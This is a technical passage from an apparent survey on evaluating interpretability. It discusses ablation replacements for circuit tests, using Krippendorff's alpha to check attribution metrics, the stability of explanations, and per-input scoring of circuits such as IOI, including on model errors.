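Circuit tests also need something to fill the gap, and each option removes something different:

| Replacement for a component's output | What it removes | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Everything, including what is the same on every prompt | The component may never output anything like zero |
| Mean over a reference set | Whatever varies across that set | The average may match no real prompt |
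| Its output on a random other prompt | Whatever varies across the set | It brings in the other prompt's information |
| Its output on a matched counterfactual input | Whatever differs between the two inputs | What they share may still give away part of the answer |
| A learned constant | Whatever varies across the task's prompts | The fitting may flatter the circuit |

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways a replacement can hurt performance. It can remove information the model needs, or it can mislead the model, which they call spoofing. For example, replacing a name mover's output with its output on a prompt whose answer is "Sally" removes the signal for "Mary" and also pushes the model towards "Sally".

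To reduce spoofing, they search for the constant that does the least damage:

a* = the value of a that minimises the average over x of L(M(x, a), M(x))

Here M(x) is the model's normal prediction on input x, M(x, a) is its prediction with the component's output fixed at a, and L measures the difference between the two. The search for the best constant a starts from the mean and improves it step by step. No replacement that ignores the current input can have a lower average loss than the best constant. The expected loss of a randomly chosen replacement is an average of the losses of the constants it is drawn from, and that average can't be lower than the lowest of those losses.

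For the median component on indirect object identification (IOI), this optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 33.0% as much as mean ablation and 17.7% as much as using values from random prompts. Most of a typical component's apparent importance under those three methods was therefore due to spoofing. The choice of replacement also affected comparisons between circuits. When Li and Janson used the older replacements, an automated search found circuits with fewer edges than the hand-built IOI circuit and 84–85% less loss. With learned constants, the best circuit of the same size had only 29% less loss.

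Li and Janson regard the learned constant as the best measure of a component's importance. It measures how well the model could do without that component's information. But the evaluator has adjusted the model to compensate for the removal, so the test should use prompts that were not used to fit the constant.

Results differ on whether replacing a part with zero does more damage than replacing it with its mean, though researchers often describe zero as the harshest choice. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found that circuits needed more components to perform well under zero ablation than under mean ablation. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that zero did much less damage than the mean in small image classifiers.

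Copying values from real runs can also make a network's activations unnatural. If two numbers inside the network are always both high or both low, replacing one of them can create a mismatch that never occurs naturally. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) proves that enough swaps of this kind will produce unnatural activations in most cases, and finds such shifts with three popular techniques. In the worst case, a patch gives the expected answer by a route the model doesn't normally use. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) gives real models extra pathways that do nothing on ordinary prompts, so that researchers can check whether their methods detect these false successes.

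### How far the 87% moved

The evaluator must also choose between node ablation, which replaces a component's output for every later component that reads it, and edge ablation, which replaces it for only one of them. When they replaced outputs with zero, Bayat Makou and colleagues found that circuits in their larger models kept 35–90% accuracy under node ablation and at most 0.5% under edge ablation. Node ablation can be an easier test to pass because it keeps every connection between the remaining components.

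In 2024, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, listed six ways in which ablation setups differ:

- the size of the parts, such as whole attention heads or single neurons
- whether the test cuts nodes, edges or complete paths
- the replacement value
- whether it applies at every word position or only at some
- whether the test breaks a clean run or repairs a counterfactual one
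- whether it ablates the circuit or everything outside it

They compared seven well-known studies, and no two had used the same combination.

Miller and colleagues retested the IOI circuit, which had recovered 87% of GPT-2 small's logit difference. Wang and colleagues had described the circuit as a set of edges at particular word positions, but tested it by ablating nodes, replacing their activations with means over prompts with three different names. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead, which matches the description better, the median rose well above 100% and the average to nearly 150%. Scores fell when they used individual prompts rather than means, or ablated at every position, and some setups gave scores below zero. Scores also rose with the number of prompts in the mean.

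Different replacements can define different tasks, so these results don't show that one setup is correct. Miller and colleagues demonstrate this with a tiny model that reports what share of the characters so far are "x". One edge carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. The edge belongs in the circuit under zero ablation, which destroys that information, but not under patching from another input, which leaves it intact. An earlier study had compared circuits found by patching with a reference circuit based on zero ablation, and its three search methods seemed to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues used the same ablation for both, all three methods recovered the reference circuit perfectly.

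### Fixing the replacement in advance

Miller and colleagues recommend that researchers describe their procedure exactly. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) goes further and treats the circuit and its patching setup as a single object to evaluate. But researchers often leave the replacement value, the metric and the reference set unstated, as *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) notes.

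A reasonable procedure for an evaluator would be:

1. Write down the question. To learn how GPT-2 small chooses between two names, use counterfactual prompts that change only the names. To learn why it produces a name at all, use zero or a mean over ordinary text rather than over IOI prompts.
2. Specify the replacement completely, including the reference set and the word positions. If the claim is about edges, ablate edges.
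3. Fix these choices before scoring any explanation.
4. Repeat the test with at least one other replacement that asks nearly the same question, and report both results.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) follows the last step by rerunning its main zero-ablation experiments with mean ablation. The second replacement should be close in meaning to the first, because zero and a task mean can give different results simply by testing different things. A disagreement between close alternatives is more worrying. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that circuits did slightly better on the range of inputs they came from than on other ranges. This advantage was statistically significant in every model when the replacements came from individual counterfactual inputs, but not in any model when the replacement was the mean over those inputs.

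## Checking feature attributions over a whole dataset

Once an evaluator has chosen a criterion and a replacement, they can score every attribution method on every input and compare the average scores. But if the best method differs from input to input, the averages are a poor guide to which method will do best on a new input. So the evaluator should check whether the metric ranks the methods in the same order on inputs throughout the dataset.

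### Images as raters

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, borrowed a test from psychology, where researchers measure how far different raters agree. They treated each image as a rater. On each image, the metric's scores put the attribution methods in order, and Krippendorff's alpha measures how similar these orders are:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the observed disagreement between images, and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. An alpha of 1 means that every image produces the same order, 0 means that the orders are no more alike than random ones, and a negative value means systematic disagreement.

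Suppose a metric ranks methods A, B and C on three images:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Image 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Image 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

D_o is the average squared difference between a method's ranks on two images, taken over all methods and pairs of images. A's ranks are 1, 1 and 2, so its squared differences are 0, 1 and 1. B's are also 0, 1 and 1, and C's are all zero. The nine squares add up to 4, so D_o = 4/9 = 0.44. D_e is the average squared difference over all 36 possible pairs of the nine ranks, regardless of method or image. Those squares add up to 54, so D_e = 54/36 = 1.5 and alpha is 1 − 0.44/1.5 = 0.70. If the ranking on image 3 had instead been C, A, B, alpha would drop to 0.11, even though the rankings on the other two images would still be identical.

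With two methods and many images, alpha is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of images on which the better method ranks first.

| Share of images on which the better method wins | Alpha |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.04 |
| 70% | 0.16 |
| 80% | 0.36 |
| 90% | 0.64 |

Tomsett and colleagues note that researchers often consider alpha values below 0.65 unreliable. *When a Relation Tells More Than a Concept* (2024), which used alpha to compare human raters, sets the threshold at 0.67. This is a strict standard for attribution metrics, because a method that ranks first on nine images out of ten still falls just short of it.

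### Low agreement on 10,000 images

Tomsett and colleagues trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photos in ten classes, and explained its answers on all 10,000 test images. They compared four attribution methods: the size of the gradient, the gradient multiplied by the input, deep Taylor decomposition (which passes relevance back through the network layer by layer), and DeepSHAP (a fast approximation of Shapley values). They also included an edge detector, which outlines the shapes in a photo without using the classifier.

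Their main metric removes up to 100 of an image's 1,024 pixels and averages the drop in confidence along the way, much like a deletion curve. One version removes the highest-scoring pixels first, so a large drop is good. The other removes the lowest-scoring pixels first, so a small drop is good. A separate metric correlates each pixel's score with the effect of removing that pixel alone. With the mean color as the replacement and 100 pixels removed in the first two rows, the alphas were:

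| Metric | With the edge detector | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring pixels first | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| Lowest-scoring pixels first | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| Single-pixel correlation | 0.18 | 0.04 |

The alpha of 0.48 was the highest in any of the tests, with a 99.9% confidence interval from 0.46 to 0.50. It was partly due to the edge detector, which ranked low on this metric so regularly that it made the whole ranking look more consistent. An evaluator can therefore raise alpha by adding an obviously bad method to the comparison.

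The two versions of the main metric also gave opposite rankings. When the highest-scoring pixels were removed first, either gradient times input or DeepSHAP ranked highest, depending on what replaced the pixels. When the lowest-scoring pixels were removed first, the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition ranked highest and gradient times input ranked last. The edge detector's high rank can't come from explaining the classifier. It gives low scores to large areas of even color, and filling those areas with the mean color removes little that the classifier needs.

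Negative scores also affected the results. Gradient times input and DeepSHAP give negative scores to pixels that seem to count against the answer, and the second version removes those pixels first. On most images the classifier was already almost certain, and these two methods did worse than random removal. They did better than random removal on the 1,600 images where the classifier's confidence was 0.8 or lower.

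### Narrow intervals around a misleading average

The averages didn't show these problems. Their 95% confidence intervals were so narrow that they were barely visible on the plots, because a confidence interval for a mean measures uncertainty about the mean, which shrinks as the sample grows, and not how much individual images differ.

Suppose method A scores 0.02 higher than method B on average, and the difference has a standard deviation of 0.2 across images. With 10,000 images, the 95% interval for the average difference runs from 0.016 to 0.024, so A is clearly better on average. But if the differences follow a bell curve, A beats B on only 54% of images. Knowing that A is better on average is therefore almost no help to someone who has to trust the explanation of a single image. Tomsett and colleagues found that scores varied widely around every mean, and say that earlier work had reported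 only the means.

Alpha may be low because the metric is noisy or because different methods really are best on different images. Tomsett and colleagues saw some sign of real differences, since scores depended on the class of the image, with frogs standing out. High alpha doesn't prove that a metric is good, since a metric that ranked the edge detector first on every image would be perfectly consistent but useless. Tomsett and colleagues tested one model on one dataset, and they present their results as a demonstration that metrics can be unreliable, not that all of them are.

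Repeating a measurement on the same image can show how much of the variation in scores is noise. Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, did this for a version of faithfulness correlation, which removes random groups of pixels. They ran it 100 times on each of 256 images and compared the variation within images to the total variation. On large photos, removing whole segments instead of scattered pixels made the metric much less noisy and raised its alpha.

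### Alpha on other datasets and models

Gevaert and colleagues compared 14 methods on eight datasets, using 256 correctly classified images from each. Most alphas were low, and they tended to be highest on the two simplest datasets, which contain small grayscale images. No metric was the most consistent on every dataset.

They also reported the share of images on which one method beats another, which is easier to interpret than alpha. The better method depended on the dataset. DeepSHAP, a slower extension of DeepLIFT, did better on 60–80% of ImageNet photos for most metrics, but DeepLIFT did better on most images of handwritten digits for almost every metric. With 256 images, such a share has a margin of error of about six percentage points, so most of these differences are too large to be sampling error.

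Alpha also depends on the model's training. Gomez and Mouchère (2023), in *Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification*, ranked 12 methods with eight metrics on five datasets, using 100 to 200 images from each. They compared standard training with a version that added damaged images and discouraged overconfidence. On photos of cars, the modified training raised alpha from 0.07 to 0.36 for one metric but lowered it from 0.53 to 0.42 for another. Alpha rose by an average of 0.07 across all metrics and datasets. As with ROAR, the result applies only to the newly trained model.

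Gomez and Mouchère also estimated how few images they would need to get the same winner 95% of the time. Under standard training, they needed an average of 26% of their images to choose among four gradient-based methods and 81% to choose among three methods of different types. The necessary sample size therefore depends on which methods are being compared, so an evaluator can't simply copy it from another study.

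The highest alphas come from a test that doesn't remove any part of the image. In *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024) put four photos into a mosaic, two of them from the class they wanted to explain, and measured how much of the positive attribution fell on those two. For a ResNet50, alpha was 0.88 on mosaics of cats and sports cars, and 0.71 on 10,000 mosaics drawn from all 1,000 ImageNet classes. For VGG11, a smaller network, alpha stayed below 0.6.

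This test doesn't require choosing a replacement value, but it assumes that the evidence for a class lies in the photos of that class. It also doesn't measure whether a map highlights the right part of a photo. Fresz and colleagues point out that a map with one highlighted pixel could get a perfect score. Other metrics calculated from the same mosaics usually ranked the methods differently, even though most of them were consistent from image to image.

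More recent work compares methods image by image, without relying on alpha. Kavak and Wachinger (2026), in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, tested 15 methods with nine metrics on six combinations of dataset and classifier, each with 1,000 to 1,480 images. They compared their best method, which averages integrated gradients over 16 baselines of random noise, with one that averages 16 different paths from a single noise baseline. The best method was significantly better in 40 of 48 tests and significantly worse in one. Its average deletion score was 0.090 against 0.099 (lower is better), and its average insertion score was 0.458 against 0.417.

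Comparing methods on the same images removes the variation due to some images being harder than others. But these are still tests of whether the average difference is zero. With 1,000 images and bell-shaped differences, a method that wins on only 53% of images can pass a single test at the usual 5% level, before any correction for running many tests. Kavak and Wachinger also used the mean color as the replacement throughout, and Picard and colleagues had found that deletion rankings can change with the choice of replacement.

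### Stability under small changes

An evaluator can also compare an explanation with the explanations of nearly identical inputs. If an invisible change to a photo rearranges its attribution map, users have reason to doubt the map. Write φ(x) for the attribution scores of input x, y for a slightly altered input, and ‖ ‖ for the size of a difference (for instance, the square root of the summed squares). Two common measures are

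maximum sensitivity = the largest value of ‖φ(y) − φ(x)‖

local Lipschitz estimate = the largest value of ‖φ(y) − φ(x)‖ / ‖y − x‖

where y ranges over all inputs within a small distance r of x (and differs from x in the second formula). Maximum sensitivity measures the largest change in the scores. The Lipschitz estimate measures the largest change relative to the size of the alteration.

Suppose an input has scores (0.6, 0.8). An alteration of size 0.1 changes them to (0.8, 0.6), a difference of 0.28. An alteration of size 0.01 changes them to (0.66, 0.75), a difference of 0.08. The maximum sensitivity is the larger difference, 0.28, which comes from the larger alteration. The Lipschitz estimate divides each difference by the size of its alteration and takes the larger result, which is 7.8 for the smaller alteration, compared with 2.8 for the larger one.

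Researchers cannot try every y, so they try a random sample. Gevaert and colleagues used 50 altered copies of each image. The result can underestimate the true maximum but never overestimate it, and it requires 50 extra attributions per image. Because such tests take so much computation, *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) reports faithfulness on 1,000 images but robustness on only 100. It also uses the average change instead of the maximum, which makes a rare large change easy to miss.

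Formal requirements don't necessarily rule out the perfectly stable but constant explanations that Yeh and colleagues warned about. Tomsett and colleagues note that giving every pixel an equal share of the attribution satisfies several published requirements, including continuity.

Large changes in an explanation can also be correct. Suppose a model outputs the larger of two features, so f(a, b) = max(a, b). At (1.00, 0.99), the output depends on a, and the gradient is (1, 0). At (0.99, 1.00), the output is still 1.00 but now depends on b, and the gradient is (0, 1). Both gradients are exactly right, even though the Lipschitz ratio for this pair is 100, which suggests severe instability. Shapley values with a baseline of zero are also correct by their own definition, but they only move from (0.505, 0.495) to (0.495, 0.505) because they also count the output each feature would produce without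 the other.

The same thing happens in real networks, many of which have piecewise linear outputs. The gradient is constant within each piece and jumps at the border. Sarpong and Commey describe attacks that exploit this with almost imperceptible changes to an image, which substantially change the attribution map but leave the prediction nearly the same. High sensitivity may therefore reflect the shape of the model's function rather than an error in the attribution method.

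A stability score should be paired with a test of whether the explanation changes when it should. Kavak and Wachinger kept the image the same, asked for an explanation of a different class, and measured the similarity between the two maps, where 1 means identical. Two older methods, deconvolution and guided backpropagation, scored 0.9999 and 0.98, so their maps hardly depended on the class. Yet their highest-scoring pixel fell inside the right object on 78% and 84% of images, so a gallery of example maps would look convincing. The best method in the comparison scored 0.40. Randomized-model checks apply the same principle by changing the network's weights instead of the class.

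### When methods disagree about the same input

The two-feature example also shows that methods can contradict each other. For (1.00, 0.99), the gradient gives b no importance, while Shapley values make b almost as important as a. Sarpong and Commey cite a study by Krishna and colleagues that measured such disagreement among six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

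Much of this may come from the methods' different definitions of importance, so Sarpong and Commey suggest investigating it in this order:

1. Check that both methods explain the same output and divide the input into the same features.
2. Compare their baselines and what each method means by a missing feature.
3. Rerun each method with more samples or steps to see how much of the gap is approximation error.
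4. Report a substantive disagreement only if the gap remains after these checks.

In the two-feature example, both methods explain the same outputs using the same features, and both calculations are exact. Only Shapley values use a baseline, so the results differ because the methods define attribution differently. It would be more worrying if two runs of the same method ranked the features differently.

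Agreement between methods can be just as misleading. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested attribution on the features of a sparse autoencoder. This is a separate network that rewrites a layer's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once, in the hope that each has a recognizable meaning. Their autoencoder had 32,768 features and took its input from layer 7 of GPT-2 small. They trained a small neural network to use 116 of these features to predict whether a movie review was positive. They then scored the features with SHAP (a family of methods based on Shapley values), integrated gradients and gradient times input.

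To find out what the features did, the researchers changed each one inside GPT-2 small and measured the effect on the logit difference between "wonderful" and "awful". The three methods' feature rankings correlated with each other at 0.42 to 0.80, but with the size of the measured effects at only 0.20 to 0.28. Their correlations with the direction of the effects were between −0.16 and −0.03, and none of these was statistically significant.

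This gap may come partly from the design, because the attribution scores explain the small network, while the experiments change GPT-2 small, which may use the same features differently. The scores could be right about the small network and still have little to do with the language model. Xie and Al-Moubayed also tried a linear classifier, for which the three methods are mathematically identical. They report that four of eight tests were significant, but this counts one result three times. Counting it once leaves two of four tests significant.

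Xie and Al-Moubayed also compared SHAP scores for individual sentences with SHAP scores averaged over the dataset. On 100 sentences, the individual scores predicted the size of the effects better every time. But many features that matter on average are inactive in any one sentence, and removing an inactive feature has no effect. Among active features only, the averaged scores predicted size better for the small network, with a correlation of 0.37 against 0.08 for the individual scores. The individual scores predicted direction better, with a correlation of 0.09 against −0.44, but only because the averaged scores were badly wrong.

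A further test used 100 pairs of sentences with a known difference. When the researchers added a clause expressing a sentiment, SHAP ranked a changed feature above an unchanged one 79% of the time. When they deleted the sentiment word instead, it did so 52% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. A method's success on one kind of edit therefore doesn't show that it will succeed on the other.

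### What the impossibility theorem rules out

Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, for sufficiently flexible families of models, attribution methods with two popular properties, completeness and linearity, can do no better than random guessing at some questions about how a model behaves near an input. Completeness here means that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its baseline output. Linearity means that the explanation of a sum of models is the sum of their explanations. Integrated gradients and Shapley values have both properties.

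Two models with a single feature show why. The baseline is 0 and the input is 1:

| | Output at 0 | Output at 0.5 | Output at 1 | Output at 1.1 | Score of any complete method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.1 | 1 |
| Model 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 |

Completeness requires the score to be f(1) − f(0) = 1 in both cases. A slight increase in the feature raises the output of Model 1 and lowers that of Model 2, so you can't tell from the score which will happen. The same ambiguity arises in models with many features that add up a separate function of each one. Kavak and Wachinger show that, for these models, integrated gradients and related methods give each feature the difference between its function's values at the input and at the baseline, whatever path they follow.

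The theorem depends on the family of models being flexible enough to bend between the baseline and the input, as Model 2 does. If the user knows that the model is linear, the sign of the score reveals the direction. The theorem is also a worst-case result, so it doesn't show that attributions are uninformative for a particular trained network.

Methods that are not complete can avoid this problem. The gradient at the input is 1 for Model 1 and −2 for Model 2, which shows how each model responds to small changes in the feature. Running each model at 1.1 also shows this, without any attribution method. Complete methods instead correctly measure how far the feature moved the output from its baseline value.

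Every complete method gives Models 1 and 2 the same score, so the methods agree perfectly but still can't be used to answer the question. Sarpong and Commey interpret the theorem as showing that disagreement between methods is mathematically unavoidable, but that doesn't follow from this argument.

### The order of the checks

It makes sense to run the cheap checks first, since they can eliminate a method or metric before the expensive ones begin. Gevaert and colleagues recommend choosing a control, using a small pilot to select metrics, comparing every method with the control, and then comparing the best few methods in detail. Combined with the other checks, this gives the following order:

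1. Fix the question and the setup. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI scans, warns that results can depend on the size of the removed regions, the replacement, and whether the metric follows the predicted class or the correct one.
2. Rerun each method and metric on the same inputs with new random seeds. If the results change much, use more samples.
3. Drop methods whose explanations hardly change with the class or the model's weights.
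4. Run a pilot that includes a random ranking or an edge detector, and calculate alpha with and without it. In their ImageNet example, Gevaert and colleagues used 64 images, discarded metrics with an alpha below 0.3, and then removed metrics that largely duplicated each other. Relevance to the question should come before consistency, because a metric can be consistently wrong.
5. Score the remaining methods on a fresh random sample. For each pair of methods, report the average difference and the share of inputs on which each one wins, both with confidence intervals. Estimating that share to within five percentage points takes about 385 inputs. Report results by class or type of input as well.
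6. Measure stability on a random subset, and look at the inputs with the largest jumps to see whether the model's reasoning may have changed.
7. Investigate the inputs on which the best methods still disagree.

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting the results. Three items define the question: the model and the output being explained, what counts as a feature, and the baseline. Four describe the method: how it represents missing features, its path or sampling scheme, which formal properties it satisfies, and its approximation error and random seeds. The last three cover the evidence: a check that the scores depend on the model or its training data, at least one measure each of faithfulness and stability, and the known ways the method can fail in that setting.

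The checklist would make a single attribution much easier to reproduce, but it has no item for the number of inputs or the variation between them. Its sample report on a credit-risk model gives an infidelity of 0.012, but not the number of applicants this covers or how much it varies among them. For claims about a whole dataset, evaluators should add the sample size, the spread of scores and the share of inputs on which each method scores best.

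## Scoring a circuit on each input as well as on average

A circuit's average score doesn't show how many of a task's inputs it fits. Wang and colleagues' IOI circuit recovered 87% of GPT-2 small's average logit difference. That average could come from recovering 87% on every prompt, or from matching the model almost perfectly on most prompts and reversing its answer on the rest. Anyone using the circuit to predict the model's behavior on a new prompt needs to know which of these is true.

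### The worst of a million comparisons

Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) ran an early test of this kind in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, using published circuits for the IOI, greater-than and docstring tasks. In the greater-than task, GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16" with a later year. In the docstring task, a four-layer model reads a Python function and predicts which argument its documentation should describe next. For each task, they drew 1,000 prompts and 1,000 counterfactual prompts, paired every prompt with every counterfactual, and patched everything outside the circuit on all million pairs.

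They compared outputs using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which covers every possible next word and not just the two candidate names:

KL = sum over words w of M(w) · log(M(w) / C(w))

Here M(w) is the model's probability for word w and C(w) is the circuit's. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical, and it has no upper limit. If the model gives "Mary" 0.9 and "John" 0.1, a circuit that gives them 0.6 and 0.4 has a divergence of 0.23, and one that gives 0.1 and 0.9 has a divergence of 1.76. If the model is certain of one word, the formula reduces to −log C(w), so a divergence of 5.15 would mean the circuit gives that word a probability of 1 in 172.

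| KL divergence | IOI | Docstring | Greater-than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5.15 | 3.91 | 2.09 |
| 95th percentile | 7.99 | 6.66 | 3.77 |
| 99th percentile | 9.25 | 8.03 | 4.23 |
| Maximum | 14.64 | 12.07 | 5.31 |

The worst IOI prompt was "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to". The model's top choice was "Tiffany", and the circuit's was "them".

uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso noticed that the worst cases often involved a "kiss" or a "necklace", and they speculate that components outside the circuit respond to romantic objects. Their list of the ten worst pairs is weak support for this. Six pairs mention a kiss or a necklace, but four of those six use the same prompt, and the remaining four pairs all mention a basketball. Their breakdown of the full sample by object is more convincing, because "kiss" and "necklace" did especially badly there too, along with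 some other combinations of object and place. The dataset contains only eight objects, so the circuit could do worse still on others.

A circuit's score on an input also depends on the counterfactual prompt. Five of the ten worst IOI pairs share one counterfactual, in which Daniel gives a drink. In the docstring task, seven of the ten worst pairs share a counterfactual with an argument called "file". In all seven, the circuit's top prediction was "file", which doesn't appear in the real prompt. This looks like what Li and Janson call spoofing, where the replacement itself misleads the model.

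Pairing every prompt with every counterfactual made the test deliberately harsher than the original IOI tests, which kept the same place and object in both prompts. In Wang and colleagues' explanation, the place and object play no part in choosing the name, so uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso argue that changing them should do no harm. But when the places and objects matched, the mean divergence for IOI fell from 5.15 to 0.59, and the 99th percentile fell from 9.25 to 2.49. Most of the average IOI divergence in the table therefore comes from the mismatch.

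The matched results still have a long tail, with a maximum of 8.83, more than 15 standard deviations above the mean. In each of the ten worst matched pairs listed, the model's top choice is the right name, but the circuit's is the giver's name. Seven of those ten prompts mention a kiss or a necklace.

A high divergence doesn't always mean a wrong answer. In all ten of the worst greater-than pairs in the harsh test, the circuit's top choice matched the model's. Those prompts had late starting years, such as 1694, which leave few valid completions, while the counterfactual years ended in 01 and allowed almost any. The circuit probably spread its probability over too many years while still ranking the same one first. An evaluator should therefore look at the answers in the tail as well as the divergences.

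### How many inputs a percentile needs

A percentile calculated from a sample can be too low by chance. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso give a rule for finding a value that is very probably at least as high as the true percentile:

1. Choose the percentile p, a tolerance ε and a confidence level.
2. Score n independent inputs and sort the scores from low to high.
3. Use the score at position (p + ε) · n, rounded up, as the upper bound.

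For the 95th percentile, with a tolerance of one percentage point and 95% confidence, n is 1,282 and the bound is the 1,231st lowest score. The bound is too low only if at least 1,231 of the inputs score below the true 95th percentile. Each input does so with probability 0.95, so the expected number is 1,218, and the binomial probability of 1,231 or more is less than 5%. The calculation makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution of scores.

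A looser tolerance requires far fewer inputs. With a tolerance of four points, 59 inputs are enough, and the bound is the highest score among them. The chance that all 59 fall below the true 95th percentile is 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. Bounding rarer failures requires more inputs. A bound on the 99.9th percentile, with a tolerance of 0.05 points and 99.9% confidence, requires 31,236.

The bound on the 95th percentile requires independent inputs, but a million pairs built from 1,000 prompts and 1,000 counterfactuals are not independent. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest counting them as 1,000 independent samples, which they consider conservative. This lowers the confidence in their bound to about 92%, at a tolerance of one percentage point. No sample size can bound the maximum, because a rare input outside the sample could be worse.

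### Prompts the model gets wrong

GPT-2 small rarely makes mistakes on IOI, so a circuit can fail to reproduce nearly all of them and still match the model on almost every prompt. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* scored each circuit separately on the prompts the model got right and the prompts it got wrong. The model preferred the wrong name on 884 of the paper's 100,000 IOI prompts. On these, a circuit counted as agreeing only if it gave the same wrong answer.

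They tested the hand-built circuit and circuits from three automated methods. ACDC removes edges one at a time as long as the output barely changes, and Edge Pruning learns by gradient descent which edges to keep. The third was EAP-IG. With mean ablation, the results were as follows (the last column combines the two before it in proportion to the number of prompts):

| Circuit | Normalised faithfulness | Agreement when the model is right | Agreement when it is wrong | Overall agreement |
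|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-built | 0.96 | 99.5% | 15.2% | 98.8% |
| ACDC | 1.17 | 97.3% | 11.8% | 96.5% |
| EAP-IG | 0.99 | 99.1% | 41.7% | 98.6% |
| Edge Pruning | 1.49 | 98.3% | 11.4% | 97.5% |

Overall agreement of 98.8% is much less impressive than it sounds. A rule that always gives the right name would agree with the model on 99.1% of these prompts, more than any of the four circuits, but would explain none of the model's errors.

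Normalised faithfulness can also hide differences between the model and the circuit on individual inputs. Suppose the model's logit differences on four prompts are 5, 4, 3.3 and −0.3, and the circuit's is 3 on all four. Both average 3, so if the fully ablated model averages 0, the circuit's normalised faithfulness is 1, a perfect score. But the model gets the fourth prompt wrong and the circuit gets it right.

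On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, a circuit with 1% of the edges in Google's Gemma-2 2B reproduced 80.3% of the model's right answers but only 54.4% of its wrong ones. The rarity of errors doesn't fully explain this gap, because 38.4% of the examples used to find the circuit were errors. All three automated search methods were also designed to match the model's whole output distribution, including on its errors, so the gap doesn't seem to come from the methods favoring correct answers.

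Giving IOI errors half of the total weight in ACDC's search raised agreement on errors from 9.3% to 37.0% but lowered agreement on right answers from 98.7% to 91.0%. Over 100,000 prompts with 884 errors, the circuit would match about 245 more errors and about 7,600 fewer right answers. Searching on 500 errors and 500 correct examples gave similar results, with 44.2% agreement on errors and 91.4% on right answers.

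### Close calls

Models tend to make mistakes when their top two answers have nearly equal scores. On such prompts, a small inaccuracy in the circuit can flip its answer whether or not the model was right, so some of the gap between errors and correct answers may only reflect how close the scores were. To check this, *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* pairs each error with a prompt the model answered correctly, matching the score difference between the top two answers to within 0.1.

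Comparing errors only with equally close right answers removes the gap in agreement on some tasks. A circuit with 2% of the edges of Llama-3.1 8B agreed with the model on 80.0% of the ARC-Challenge questions the model got right and 54.9% of those it got wrong. On the right answers that were as close as the errors, agreement was 46.7%. On the easier ARC questions, circuits in Gemma still had gaps of 15 to 21 percentage points in this comparison at three of the sizes tested.

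On IOI, every gap remained, though some shrank considerably. The EAP-IG circuit's gap fell from 57 to 40 points. The hand-built circuit agreed with the model on 94.9% of the close prompts the model got right and on 14.8% of the matched errors, so the closeness of the prompts explains very little of its gap. If the circuit's inaccuracies were random, they would flip close prompts in both directions at similar rates. This circuit mostly flips them towards the right name, so it is probably missing something that pushes the model towards the wrong one.

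The docstring task is an exception to the pattern. The model gets 35% of those prompts wrong. With mean ablation, an EAP-IG circuit reproduced 69.4% of the model's errors and 65.6% of its right answers. With patching from counterfactual prompts, both figures were 66.3%. But with learned constants as replacements, the gap between right answers and errors returned, and the same circuit reproduced about 90% of the right answers and about 60% of the errors.

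A small gap can also be a bad sign. For the hand-built docstring circuit, switching from mean ablation to patching cut the gap from 41 points to 8, mainly because agreement on right answers fell from 77.1% to 47.2%. Evaluators should report both agreement figures and the number of prompts used for each, not just the gap.

If a circuit gives the right answer on a prompt where the model fails, it can't help a user diagnose the failure, because the user needs to find the part of the model that caused it. Such a circuit may still be good enough to explain how the model identifies the right name in IOI, which is arguably all an IOI circuit is meant to do. But researchers also offer circuits as explanations of what the model does on a task, and that includes its errors.

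### What the IOI circuit leaves out

The researchers then looked for the missing parts of the hand-built circuit of 26 heads. They considered 3,574 possible additions, each consisting of one head at one position. They used gradients to pick out promising candidates, then tested those directly. The search rewarded additions that reproduced more errors, and penalized larger circuits and the loss of right answers.

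They ended up with 63 additions and tested the result on 26,000 new prompts, which included 225 errors:

| | Agreement on errors | Agreement on right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original circuit | 14.2% | 99.34% |
| With 63 additions | 75.1% | 98.93% |

The larger circuit matched 137 more errors but lost 106 right answers, a net gain of 31 prompts in 26,000, so an overall agreement score would hardly have changed. Random additions with a similar structure matched between 17% and 41% of the errors. Shifting the original circuit's output towards the giver's name, until it lost as many right answers as the larger circuit, matched only 20%. The additions therefore help to identify which prompts the model gets wrong, rather than just making the circuit wrong more often.

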